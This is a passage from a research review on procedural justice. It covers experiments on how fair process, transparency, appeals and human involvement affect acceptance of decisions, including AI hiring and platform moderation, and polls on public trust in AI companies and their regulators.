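One of their comparisons does help put the Swedish results in context. The correlation was .506 for attitudes to political institutions or the system as a whole, but .395 for attitudes to particular rules and decisions. Esaiasson and colleagues similarly limit their claim to whether people accept specific decisions. They allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time, even when those procedures can't reconcile people to a decision they dislike.

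An experiment in Portugal gives this some support. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril asked 939 people to imagine a mayor choosing between restoring historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, but respondents read different accounts of how the choice was made. The experiment followed the Swedish model, except that it asked respondents how satisfied they were with the mayor's office and whether they would now be more or less willing to vote for the mayor.

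| What varied | Fair version | Unfair version | Effect of fairness on satisfaction | Effect of preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Citizens speak at a public meeting | Closed meeting decides at once | .42 | .20 |
| Neutrality | Mayor consults independent experts | Mayor consults only party colleagues | .37 | .19 |
| Transparency | Documents public before the decision | Documents available afterwards, on request | .48 | .20 |

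Fair treatment had about twice the effect of getting the preferred outcome, and it also had a larger effect on voting intentions. This reverses the Swedish finding, but the two studies differ in more than their questions. The Portuguese vignettes compared a good procedure with an openly bad one, whereas many of the Swedish ones compared procedures that a reasonable person could defend. The researchers also chose two worthy projects that people thought were about equally important, so few people would be bitter about a ramp being chosen over the project they preferred. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social networks and email, so they may not resemble Portuguese voters in general.

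Esaiasson and colleagues are pessimistic about what further improvements would achieve for "a decent democratic authority" that already makes decisions properly. An AI company that decides in private whether its own product is safe enough to sell is closer to the Portuguese mayor who consults only party colleagues. It has more room to improve, so changing its procedures could plausibly do more for its reputation than a referendum did for a Swedish school board. The change might still not lead people to accept a release they opposed.

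Magalhães and Abril also looked for Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, in which fair process matters most when outcomes are bad. It appeared clearly only in the transparency experiment. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of it. If the pattern doesn't hold for policy decisions, fair process is no more effective with the losers, whom an authority most needs to win over, than with the winners.

### Taking part, and hearing that others did

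In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen reports two survey experiments on the general public that varied whether people could influence a decision and whether it went their way. Arnesen expected both influence and a favourable outcome to make the decision more legitimate. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when they got the outcome they preferred, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the idea that citizens would rather not be much involved in politics. The result doesn't require that conclusion, since people may value having a say and still object to losing.

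Two larger experiments used constitutions, which have high stakes for people and are meant to outlast any particular government. In *A Fair Process Matters*, Hirschl and Hudson wanted to explain why governments invite the public to help write constitutions when earlier research had found that the public's suggestions rarely change the text. They surveyed people in six countries in 2021 and went back to them later with a revised text.

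In one experiment, 1,150 people in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland completed both rounds. They read five articles of an imaginary constitution, on subjects from the right to life to the powers of an ombudsperson, and some of them voted on how the drafters should change each article. The researchers then showed the voters revisions that followed all their votes, went against all of them, or were made at random. Winning on every article did not raise support for the constitution above that of a control group that had not voted, and losing on every article did not lower it. People who won on some articles and lost on others were, if anything, slightly less supportive, though the evidence for this is weak. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that a partial win makes the losses more obvious. An AI developer that asks the public about its model's rules and adopts a few of the suggestions would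 give people roughly this kind of partial win.

These results fit poorly with both accounts of why people value voice. On the instrumental account, the people who got everything they voted for should have been more supportive, and on the relational account, being asked at all should have helped. The results also fit poorly with the findings of Esaiasson and colleagues, because even the outcome had little effect here. Perhaps the effects were small because participants didn't feel strongly about a constitution that wasn't for any particular country.

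The other experiment used a full constitution of about 8,000 words, adapted from Iceland's 2011 draft. Across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 1,299 people completed both rounds. Commenting on the draft did not generally raise support, and it lowered support among Americans. Some respondents did not comment but read a description of a fair process, in which tens of thousands of people had written in, staff had analysed every submission, and the drafters had considered the submissions carefully. These respondents' support was 0.56 points higher on a ten-point scale. The drafters had not changed the text to suit the comments, and the description did not say they had. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that the appearance of a fair process is what links participation to public support.

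Their evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The same kind of description had no positive effect in the experiment with five articles. The gain of 0.56 comes from 467 people who spent at least ten minutes on the second survey. Excluding faster readers may have undermined the random assignment, because the description gave one group more to read. Hirschl and Hudson analysed the full sample country by country, and even the clearest gain, in Britain, was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People who both commented and read the description showed no clear gain either, which is odd if hearing about a fair process is what matters.

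Who else gets a hearing may also matter. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran survey experiments in Britain, Germany and the United States and found that consulting interest groups adds less to a decision's legitimacy when some types of group take part much more than others. An AI overseer that hears mainly from developers, because they have the staff and technical knowledge to respond, should expect consultation to add less to its legitimacy.

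Some people also object to who makes a decision, however well it is made. *Does multilevel government increase legitimacy* asked 1,855 Norwegians about the closure of a local school or college. People who preferred decentralised government were more supportive of the decision when local or regional government made it. They also accepted a national decision more readily if those lower levels had been involved. AI rules could meet the same objection wherever several levels of government claim the right to make them.

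### When openness helps

Transparency is cheaper than a referendum and easier to promise. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has tested it in vignette experiments, beginning with decisions in schools. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found in *Does transparency generate legitimacy* that people were more willing to accept how a decision was made if they got some insight into the reasoning. A careful explanation afterwards was enough to improve legitimacy, and full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally.

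The effect of openness also depends on the subject of the decision. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) describes an experiment with 1,032 participants. According to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), some participants read about a council that closed a library to pay for a non-profit organisation. Others read about one that built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers, a choice that could lead to deaths. The council either disclosed nothing, explained its reasons afterwards, or made the decision in full public view. With full openness, people accepted the library's closure even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, full openness made people more willing to protest, and an explanation afterwards worked better.

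De Fine Licht's *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box* draws on five experiments and concludes that transparency can even reduce perceived legitimacy, most notably in matters of life and death. She attributes this to a taboo on some trade-offs. People know in the abstract that safety budgets are limited, but watching officials weigh lives against money offends them. She does not treat this as a case for secrecy, because she regards transparency as a democratic value regardless of its effect on public opinion.

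Decisions about releasing powerful AI models can involve the same kind of trade-off. An overseer might well lose support if it published a full record of officials discussing how many deaths from a misused model would be tolerable, given the model's benefits to medicine. The public would probably accept a short statement of reasons more readily, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether those were the actual reasons for the decision.

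People may do little to check how transparent a decision was. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who thought a decision had been transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But their impression of transparency came largely from what outside sources told them, and the actual degree of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. As in the Swedish case, perception was strongly linked to acceptance but only weakly linked to what the authority did. An AI developer could publish hundreds of pages of safety documentation and find that its reputation for openness depends mainly on what journalists and critics say.

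### When people think one answer is right

In the Swedish experiments, it made no difference why someone preferred an outcome, but the psychologist Linda Skitka thinks the reason matters a great deal. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen note in *Morality and Justice* (2016) that morality can feel like an external standard that should outweigh individual preferences. Someone with a moral conviction about a decision may therefore see no reason to accept an outcome they consider wrong, however polite and careful the authority was in reaching it.

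Skitka (2001) tested this with criminal trials, where fair procedure is especially respected. Participants thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent, or to acquit one they believed guilty, whether or not the investigation had been fair. In a further study, participants thought a guilty defendant's death was equally fair whether it followed a trial or was caused by vigilantes. Procedure mattered only when the defendant's guilt was ambiguous.

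In 2008, Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned this research's claim that moral conviction overrides concern for fair process. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended the claim in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*. They wrote that among people with strong moral convictions, views of the procedure before the decision had "surprisingly little or no effect" on whether people accepted the decision or thought the outcome fair. They conceded that earlier views of the procedure sometimes predict later ones, even among people who care morally about the outcome.

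Much of this dispute depends on when researchers ask people about fairness. Ratings that people give after learning the result already reflect whether they liked it, which is path C in the Swedish model, so they will predict acceptance even if the procedure had no effect. Ratings from before the decision avoid that problem, so Skitka and Mullen's evidence seems the better guide to what an authority can achieve by improving its procedures. Even so, "often override", the wording of their title, is a safer summary than an unqualified "override".

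A Finnish experiment suggests that process still matters on a morally charged subject. In *Matter of Life or Death*, 1,243 people judged a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Getting the outcome they wanted had the largest effect on how legitimate they found the decision, but involving experts and citizens also made it more legitimate to them. Some respondents presumably had no firm moral view on euthanasia, and they may account for part of the gain.

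### How closely AI policy fits

Few people meet anyone who makes AI policy, so they will judge the process from news, cues and reputation. This makes the vignette experiments a better guide, because their respondents also knew the process only from a description, though a much clearer one than most people get of a real decision.

Only some AI decisions have high stakes. Rules on how a chatbot discusses politics resemble the library, while the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon resembles the traffic barriers, on a larger scale. Esaiasson and colleagues identify survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, in Switzerland and the United States, as the closest earlier work to their own. In those experiments, which concerned the management of environmental risks, the procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to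 them. If the same is true of AI, consultation will have the least effect on how people react to the decisions that alarm them most.

Moral conviction varies from person to person. Someone who thinks it wrong to build superhuman AI at all is unlikely to accept a new model because a regulator held a good hearing, and someone who thinks it wrong to delay medical progress may be just as unlikely to accept a ban because the process was well run.

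The long wait for results increases people's reliance on process less than one might expect, because the "outcome" in all these experiments was the decision itself, not its consequences. People who wanted a model's release blocked know at once that they lost, even if the release's effects take a long time to appear. Uncertainty should give process more weight mainly among people with no settled view of the right decision, for example on how many weeks of testing a model needs. Skitka's participants were in much the same position when they couldn't tell whether the defendant was guilty.

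## Experiments and platform data on decisions made by technology companies

Companies now let automated systems reject job applications, remove posts and decide insurance claims. Each decision affects one person, as a police stop does, but usually reaches that person as a message on a screen instead of through an official. Studies of these decisions come closer to testing procedural justice theory on technology companies than studies of policing or tax policy do, and some record what people did afterwards as well as what they said.

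### What job seekers choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers, about three-quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would prefer to face. The systems differed in six ways:

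- **Who decides.** The AI decides alone, or it screens applicants and a human chooses among those who pass, or it makes suggestions and a human decides.
- **Error rate.** The system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation.** Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" or none.
- **Opt-out.** Applicants may or may not be able to ask for a human evaluation from the start.
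- **Appeal.** A human may or may not be available to look again at a rejected application.
- **Bias audit.** The system may or may not have an independent audit for bias.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the probability that someone would choose a system. For example, the appeal's effect of 0.156 means that adding an appeal raised that probability by 15.6 percentage points, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

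| Feature | Effect on choice | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability by 0.285, so giving a human the final decision mattered about as much to job seekers as this large improvement in accuracy. The appeal, the opt-out and the explanation each had roughly half that effect, and the audit had about a quarter. An audit may make a system fairer overall, but it gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the result.

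Respondents paid surprisingly little attention to what the human does. They preferred a human who decides after AI suggestions to one who decides after AI screening by only 0.030, although under screening no human sees the applications the AI rejects. The gap stayed the same as errors became more common, even though anyone worried about wrongful rejection should then care more about the difference. An employer could apparently get most of the credit for human involvement without having anyone check the AI's rejections.

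### Why the appeal's steady value matters

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people value these procedures because they correct mistakes. On the instrumental account, an appeal should be worth more when there are more mistakes to correct. A simple version of the account would be:

value of an appeal = share of wrongful rejections it reverses × error rate × value of avoiding one percentage point of error

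The last term is 0.285 divided by 20, or about 0.014. Suppose people expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. The appeal should then have these effects:

At a 10% error rate: 0.5 × 10 × 0.014 ≈ 0.07

At a 30% error rate: 0.5 × 30 × 0.014 ≈ 0.21

The effect should triple, rising by about 0.14. In the experiment it rose by 0.001.

An ordinary significance test can't show whether a change that small means that nothing changed or that the study was too imprecise to detect a change, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they declared that they would treat any change of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval fell within those limits. The appeal's interval did, and would have even with a limit of 0.03, whereas a rise of 0.14 is far outside both limits.

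The bias audit also passed the test, but the test is much less informative for the audit because a change of 0.05 is nearly three-quarters of the audit's average effect and only about a third of the appeal's. Human involvement failed the test. Its effect was almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants (0.285 and 0.289), but it dropped to 0.239 at the highest error rate. If anything, the effect fell where it should have risen under the instrumental account. The drop was not significant in an alternative statistical model, and the researchers give it little weight.

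The size of the appeal's effect also fits poorly with the instrumental account. With a 10% error rate, offering an appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.150. By the same arithmetic, eliminating every wrongful rejection would raise it by only about 0.14, so people seem to value the appeal slightly more than eliminating all the mistakes it could correct. This comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as exchange rates.

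A defender of the instrumental account still has some replies. People may expect appeals to work badly in a system that makes many mistakes, which would offset the greater need for them. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't rule out either explanation. An appeal also gives a second chance to anyone who is rejected, including people the system was right to reject, so its usefulness may depend only partly on the rate of wrongful rejections.

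Respondents may also have simply counted how many features each system had. The opt-out, which gave people access to a human evaluation from the start, provides some evidence for this. It had as large an effect when a human was already making the decision as when the AI decided alone, which is hard to explain with any theory of why people value procedures.

The experiment is therefore evidence against a simple instrumental account, but it does not establish the relational one. People may want an appeal because it shows respect, but they may also want one because they distrust unaccountable systems. The experiment is also not a clean test of voice, because the screen listed "human re-review after rejection" without mentioning any chance for applicants to present their case. All the choices were hypothetical, and participants spent no time or effort on appeals, whereas real appeals take time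 and often fail.

### When people know what they got

The job seekers chose without receiving any decision about themselves. Two German studies questioned people after a decision, and in both the outcome mattered far more than the procedure.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, invited 929 German adults to what looked like a live trial of an AI system. Participants entered their preferences in four scenarios about work tasks, working hours, allotment gardens and kindergarten places, then waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same. There were no other people and no AI. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the scenarios, chosen at random. Before learning the result, one group saw a blank screen, another read a short statement of the factors the AI had supposedly weighed, and a third got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network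 and a table of everyone's preferences.

As in the Swedish policy experiments, people rated the same procedure as fairer when they got what they wanted. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.83 points higher for the procedure's fairness, 1.44 points higher for the outcome's fairness, and about 0.7 points higher for trust in the AI and for acceptance of the decision. The explanations had no effect on any of these measures, even among people who had lost. Esch and colleagues' Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that there was no effect, rather than just failing to detect one.

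These explanations covered how the AI allocated places but not why a particular person missed out, which is probably what a disappointed applicant most wants to know. The experiment did not test appeals, nor did it test voice, since everyone got to state their preferences. Participants also knew the decisions would not really affect them.

The other study examined real but minor decisions. In *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 students who were being assigned topics for presentations and projects in 39 courses at a German university. The same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. Some lecturers told the class that an AI had done it, while others said they had done it themselves and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. Some lecturers in each group also told students that the process was fair.

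Neither claim made a detectable difference. Average fairness ratings in the four groups ranged from 3.66 to 3.79 out of five. For each claim, the data were about five times as likely if it had no effect on fairness ratings as if it had one. Students' ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction were instead closely associated with how favourable they found their topic. This is weaker evidence than the first study's that outcomes affect such ratings, because students judged their topics in the same survey, and someone annoyed by the process may have marked down the topic as well.

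The result suggests that a company gains little by just assuring people that its process is fair. It doesn't show that fairness is unimportant, because telling students that the process was fair didn't make it fairer.

Calling the decision-maker an AI made no difference to students, whereas job seekers cared a lot about having a human decide. The task probably explains some of this difference. Participants in the 2025 experiment thought better of the AI when they saw the task as mechanical, and matching students to topics is more mechanical than judging a job candidate. The method also matters, because a conjoint experiment shows participants two systems side by side and lists every difference between them, while a student experiences only one process and has nothing to compare it with.

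Timing may also have mattered, though in the opposite direction from what Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999. In these newer studies, people choosing in advance gave a lot of weight to procedure, while people looking back gave most weight to what they got. The comparison is loose because an error rate describes a whole system, not one person's result. Still, adding the features people ask for in surveys may do little to console those a company turns down.

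### Earlier experiments on notices, audits and appeals

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people consider algorithmic decisions. Nearly all the studies came from Western democracies, and most focused on whether the outcomes were fair. Soon afterwards, a set of vignette experiments compared several procedures that companies and lawmakers had proposed.

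For *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys of between 384 and 538 people each. Respondents read 20 to 30 vignettes about everyday commercial decisions, such as which songs to suggest, which videos to take down, whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. For each vignette, they used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

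In some vignettes, the company had added a safeguard: it had notified people that a computer program made the decision, carried out an impact assessment, hired a professional to oversee the program, arranged a yearly outside audit, or offered an appeal to a review board. In the survey that mentioned safeguards but no outcomes, decisions with an appeal scored 4.5 points higher than those with only a notice. Compared with the notice, decisions with an audit scored 3 points lower, and those with a human overseer or an impact assessment scored about 6.5 points lower.

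These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and because notice was the baseline, they can't show whether a notice is better than nothing. A comparison with another survey suggests it may not be. The average rating was 18.6 in the survey with safeguards and 25.5 in a similar survey that mentioned none. Perhaps reading about a safeguard made people think about what could go wrong.

The appeal helped much more when the vignette ended badly for the person concerned:

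| Outcome for the person | Average rating, no safeguard mentioned | Average rating with an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad | −4.1 | 17.9 |

The two columns come from different surveys, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. The pattern does match Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that fair process has its strongest effect when outcomes are poor. The Swedish experiments and the German transparency experiment did not reproduce that finding. Appeals may be different because they give the loser a chance to reverse the result, which would be an instrumental reason for valuing them. This explanation is compatible with the hiring experiment, which varied the system's error rate but never told respondents that the system had rejected them.

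An appeal did not make up for a lack of neutrality. When a vignette described the decision as depending partly on the person's race, the average rating of a good outcome dropped from 33 to −34, and an appeal recovered only about 10 of those 67 points. Companies should therefore check what their systems base decisions on before adding a way to appeal them.

In Martin and Waldman's study, a human overseer did worse than a bare notice, but job seekers in the hiring experiment liked human involvement more than any other feature. This is probably because the overseer only supervised the program, while the human in the hiring experiment made the decision. Wang and colleagues point out that people who review an AI's recommendations may defer to them.

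More recent work suggests that people also mind being told that they can't easily appeal. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain vignettes about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that people could not easily challenge the AI's decisions, that nobody could properly assess them, or that the government had come to depend on the system. The study concerned governments, and people may trust companies less to begin with.

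### People whose posts a platform removed

Social media platforms can record whether people break the rules again, which vignettes can't. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide by Yale Law School's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) for people who work at platforms, describes the main studies, which are now several years old. One of the guide's writers, Matt Katsaros, worked with Tyler on the Twitter and Facebook research and had previously been a researcher at both companies. This explains the unusual access to data, but also means the guide is not an outsider's assessment.

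Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had broken a rule within the previous 30 days. They asked whether Twitter had explained its decision, let users give their point of view, treated everyone the same and shown respect. They then matched the answers to users' behaviour in the six months before the survey and the three months after it. Users who thought the process was fairer were less likely to break the rules again. Agreement with the decision to remove their tweet was not significantly associated with their later behaviour.

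This result is the closest that the evidence on technology companies comes to the theory's original claim that process matters more than outcome. It is based on real behaviour, but it is only a correlation, and people who generally respect rules may both rate the platform more highly and behave better afterwards. A similar survey of Facebook users found the same association after controlling for earlier violations. That control reduces the problem, but it doesn't account for attitudes that had not yet led to a recorded violation.

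The Facebook team also ran a randomised test in which some users received a lesson about the platform's rules in the week after a removal. These users went on to break slightly fewer rules and submitted fewer appeals. SMGI presents this as support for procedural justice, but the users may have behaved better simply because they now knew the rules, without thinking any better of Facebook. In the Twitter survey, 10% of people who had just broken a rule did not know that Twitter had any, and another 15% were unsure.

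The fall in appeals isn't clearly good news either. Fewer users may have felt that Facebook had wronged them, or more may have decided that complaining was pointless. According to the guide, an appeal should do more than correct errors, and an "appeal" button doesn't give users a voice unless it comes with somewhere to write. A platform that measures success by how few appeals it receives could end up discouraging users from voicing their objections, although the theory recommends giving them that chance.

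On Reddit, volunteer moderators remove most posts that break a community's rules and can choose whether to explain why. Jhaver and colleagues examined 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed. They estimated that explaining every removal could lower the likelihood of later removals by 20%. Longer comments were associated with better results than short tags. However, moderators may be more willing to write explanations for users who seem likely to listen, which could account for some of the difference.

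Explanations from bots were associated with the same results as explanations from humans. This is encouraging for companies with millions of users, but it differs from hiring, where people strongly prefer humans. A message that tells someone which rule they broke is useful whoever sends it, whereas an applicant who asks for a human decision wants someone to exercise judgment.

The figures describe Twitter before it changed its owner, its name and much of its approach to moderation. The general approach is still useful for AI developers, who also suspend users for breaking their rules. They could compare what happens after a bare notice with what happens after a specific explanation and a real chance to reply. If they randomly assigned users to one or the other and also asked them how fairly they had been treated, they could start to separate the effect of fairness from the effect of learning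 the rules.

### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 US Facebook users to judge moderation decisions about other people's posts. The researchers chose nine real, highly divisive posts that could each be seen as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Each participant saw four decisions, each randomly set to either remove a post or leave it up. The survey attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users.

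Participants answered five questions about each process, including whether they trusted it and whether it should have the authority to decide. On the combined scale, which had a 20-point range, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences between processes were too small to be reliable. Ratings were about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed with a decision than when they strongly disagreed.

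One of the five questions asked how satisfied people were with the decision, which would depend on whether they agreed with it, but the results were consistent when the researchers analysed each question separately. They also found no clear sign that disagreement mattered less when experts had decided. Expert panels seem to get slightly higher ratings from everyone, with no especially large gain among people who think the decision was wrong.

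Participants worried that other users on a jury would apply their own beliefs, and some objected that a jury could include just about anybody. The researchers had expected juries to do best, because they are democratic and fairly independent of the company. Reformers often recommend such independence, but participants rarely gave it as the reason for their choices. Only 8% of those who called expert panels the most impartial process mentioned it.

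About half of participants (51%) picked the algorithm as the most impartial process, but only 30% picked it as the most trustworthy, and 34% called it the least trustworthy. People who distrusted it often said it lacked human understanding or performed badly. Neutrality, one of the theory's four elements, was not enough here to earn trust without competence.

The study had only 93 participants, so its exact figures are uncertain, and using divisive posts probably made the outcome matter more than it would in routine cases. Pan and colleagues told participants very little about the experts, so the panel's advantage may have come largely from the word "expert". A real panel has named members and a record of unpopular decisions, and learning about them could raise or lower its legitimacy.

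### From one decision to the company behind the model

These studies mostly measure what people think of a decision or procedure, which may differ greatly from what they think of the company responsible. Martin and Waldman argue that a company's decisions affect its overall legitimacy, but they measured only the legitimacy of decisions, which they say deserves separate study. AI decisions often involve another company as well. If an employer buys a hiring tool that runs on a model from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a rejected applicant may blame the employer or the tool without knowing who built the model, so even a perfect appeals process might not improve the developer's reputation.

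People also deal with organizations whose practices they don't consider legitimate. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether employers have the right to make hiring decisions with AI, and the average answer was 2.85 out of five. Their average intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. About 8% doubted the practice's legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job. An AI developer can't conclude from having many users that the public accepts its right to make decisions about safety.

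A developer's most important decisions, such as whether to release a powerful model, involve no individual case for a human to review. People who never use the model also can't opt out of the risks it creates. Wang and colleagues leave open whether applicants would value procedures in the same way if they couldn't apply elsewhere. The public is in roughly that position when a developer releases a model.

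Many of the protections that job seekers valued most are therefore unavailable for these decisions. Developers and overseers have to rely much more on checks of the whole system, such as independent testing. The nearest equivalent in the hiring experiment, the bias audit, had the smallest effect of any feature. People might care more about independent tests of a model that could endanger everyone, since an appeal after a disaster would be useless, but none of these experiments measured this.

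## What the public says about AI companies and their regulators

The experiments on hiring and content moderation measured what people think of particular decisions. Opinion polls come closer to measuring what people think of AI developers and overseers as institutions. Recent polls in the United States and Britain show little trust in the companies and strong demand for regulation, but also widespread doubts about the governments that would regulate them. Hardly any poll questions are about how a company or regulator makes its decisions.

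### Trust depends on the question

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trust them a lot. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five "aren't fans".

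*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives milder figures than Quinnipiac's. They come from the polling firm Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. In March and April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI at least to some extent, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic, 73% had no opinion. The months between the polls may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably matters more. Quinnipiac asked about "leaders" of an industry, and almost everyone gave an answer. People who know little about AI companies seem to express distrust by default when a pollster asks about the people in charge.

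This fits the suggestion that views of AI companies are less settled than views of the police. If most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, they can't have judged its procedures.

Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. People in other countries are often far more positive. ChatGPT's net trust (the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who don't) is 18 in the United States and 11 in Britain, but 56 in Brazil and 73 in India.

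### Demand for rules from governments people doubt

Several polls asked about regulation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults in the spring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation, adds results from many other countries.

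| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, US | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, US | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
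| YouGov, US | Whether AI should be more or less regulated | 75% more, 9% no change, 4% less |
| YouGov, US | The federal government blocking states' own AI laws | 31% support, 40% oppose, 30% not sure |
| Stanford HAI, many countries | Trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly | 54% on average; US lowest at 31% |
| Stanford HAI, 25 countries | Trust in each power to regulate AI effectively | Medians: EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |

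Quinnipiac's 86% result on standards is more informative than its finding that 91% consider guardrails for AI important, because the question about standards mentioned a drawback. Quinnipiac also offered four options on the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Americans therefore want a lot of regulation from a government that few of them trust to provide it. Few think either party has an advantage on AI, and 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling it. Morning Consult found that Americans trust the federal government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly (net trust of −28 for the government and −14 for the companies), though this doesn't measure trust in the government to regulate AI.

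The word "independent" may explain part of this, since Quinnipiac's respondents could support independent standards without saying who should set them. People may also want regulation simply because AI worries them. In that case they are asking for an outcome and haven't said that any particular regulator has the right to decide. An overseer therefore can't treat the poll's 86% support for safety standards as support for itself.

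### A choice between kinds of regulation

Ordinary polls rarely make people choose between the things they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did so with a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They recruited 14,239 adults through online panels in seven countries. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in three ways:

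- **Objective.** The regulation would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- **Rule-maker.** Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- **Level.** It would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. The other two features each had an effect of about 3 points. Respondents preferred rules written by a government to rules written by technology firms, and international regulation to national regulation.

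The 12 points understate how often people favoured safety when they had to choose. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so the objective couldn't affect the choice. A gap of 12 points means that people chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones. If *p* is the share of direct contests that safety won, then:

0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, so *p* ≈ 0.61

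By the same arithmetic, government beat technology firms in about 53% of direct contests, which is not far from a coin toss. (Both figures are approximate because the calculation ignores survey weights.)

People's initial preference for government may have been weaker still. They saw the three topics in random order, and their preference was 4 points stronger on the second topic and 3 points stronger on the third than on the first. If the preference averaged about 3 points, it began at roughly 1 point or less. It isn't clear why the preference grew. Thinking about AI in several settings may have made people like company rules less, or they may have formed their opinions as they answered.

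Government's advantage also came from policing and warfare, which are already the state's business. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms. The results also differed by country:

| Country | Objective | Rule-maker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leans towards safety | Government | National |
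| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Leans towards safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

In China and India, the preference for safety was not quite statistically significant, but it became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the survey weights. The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, are the only countries where people did not favour international rules.

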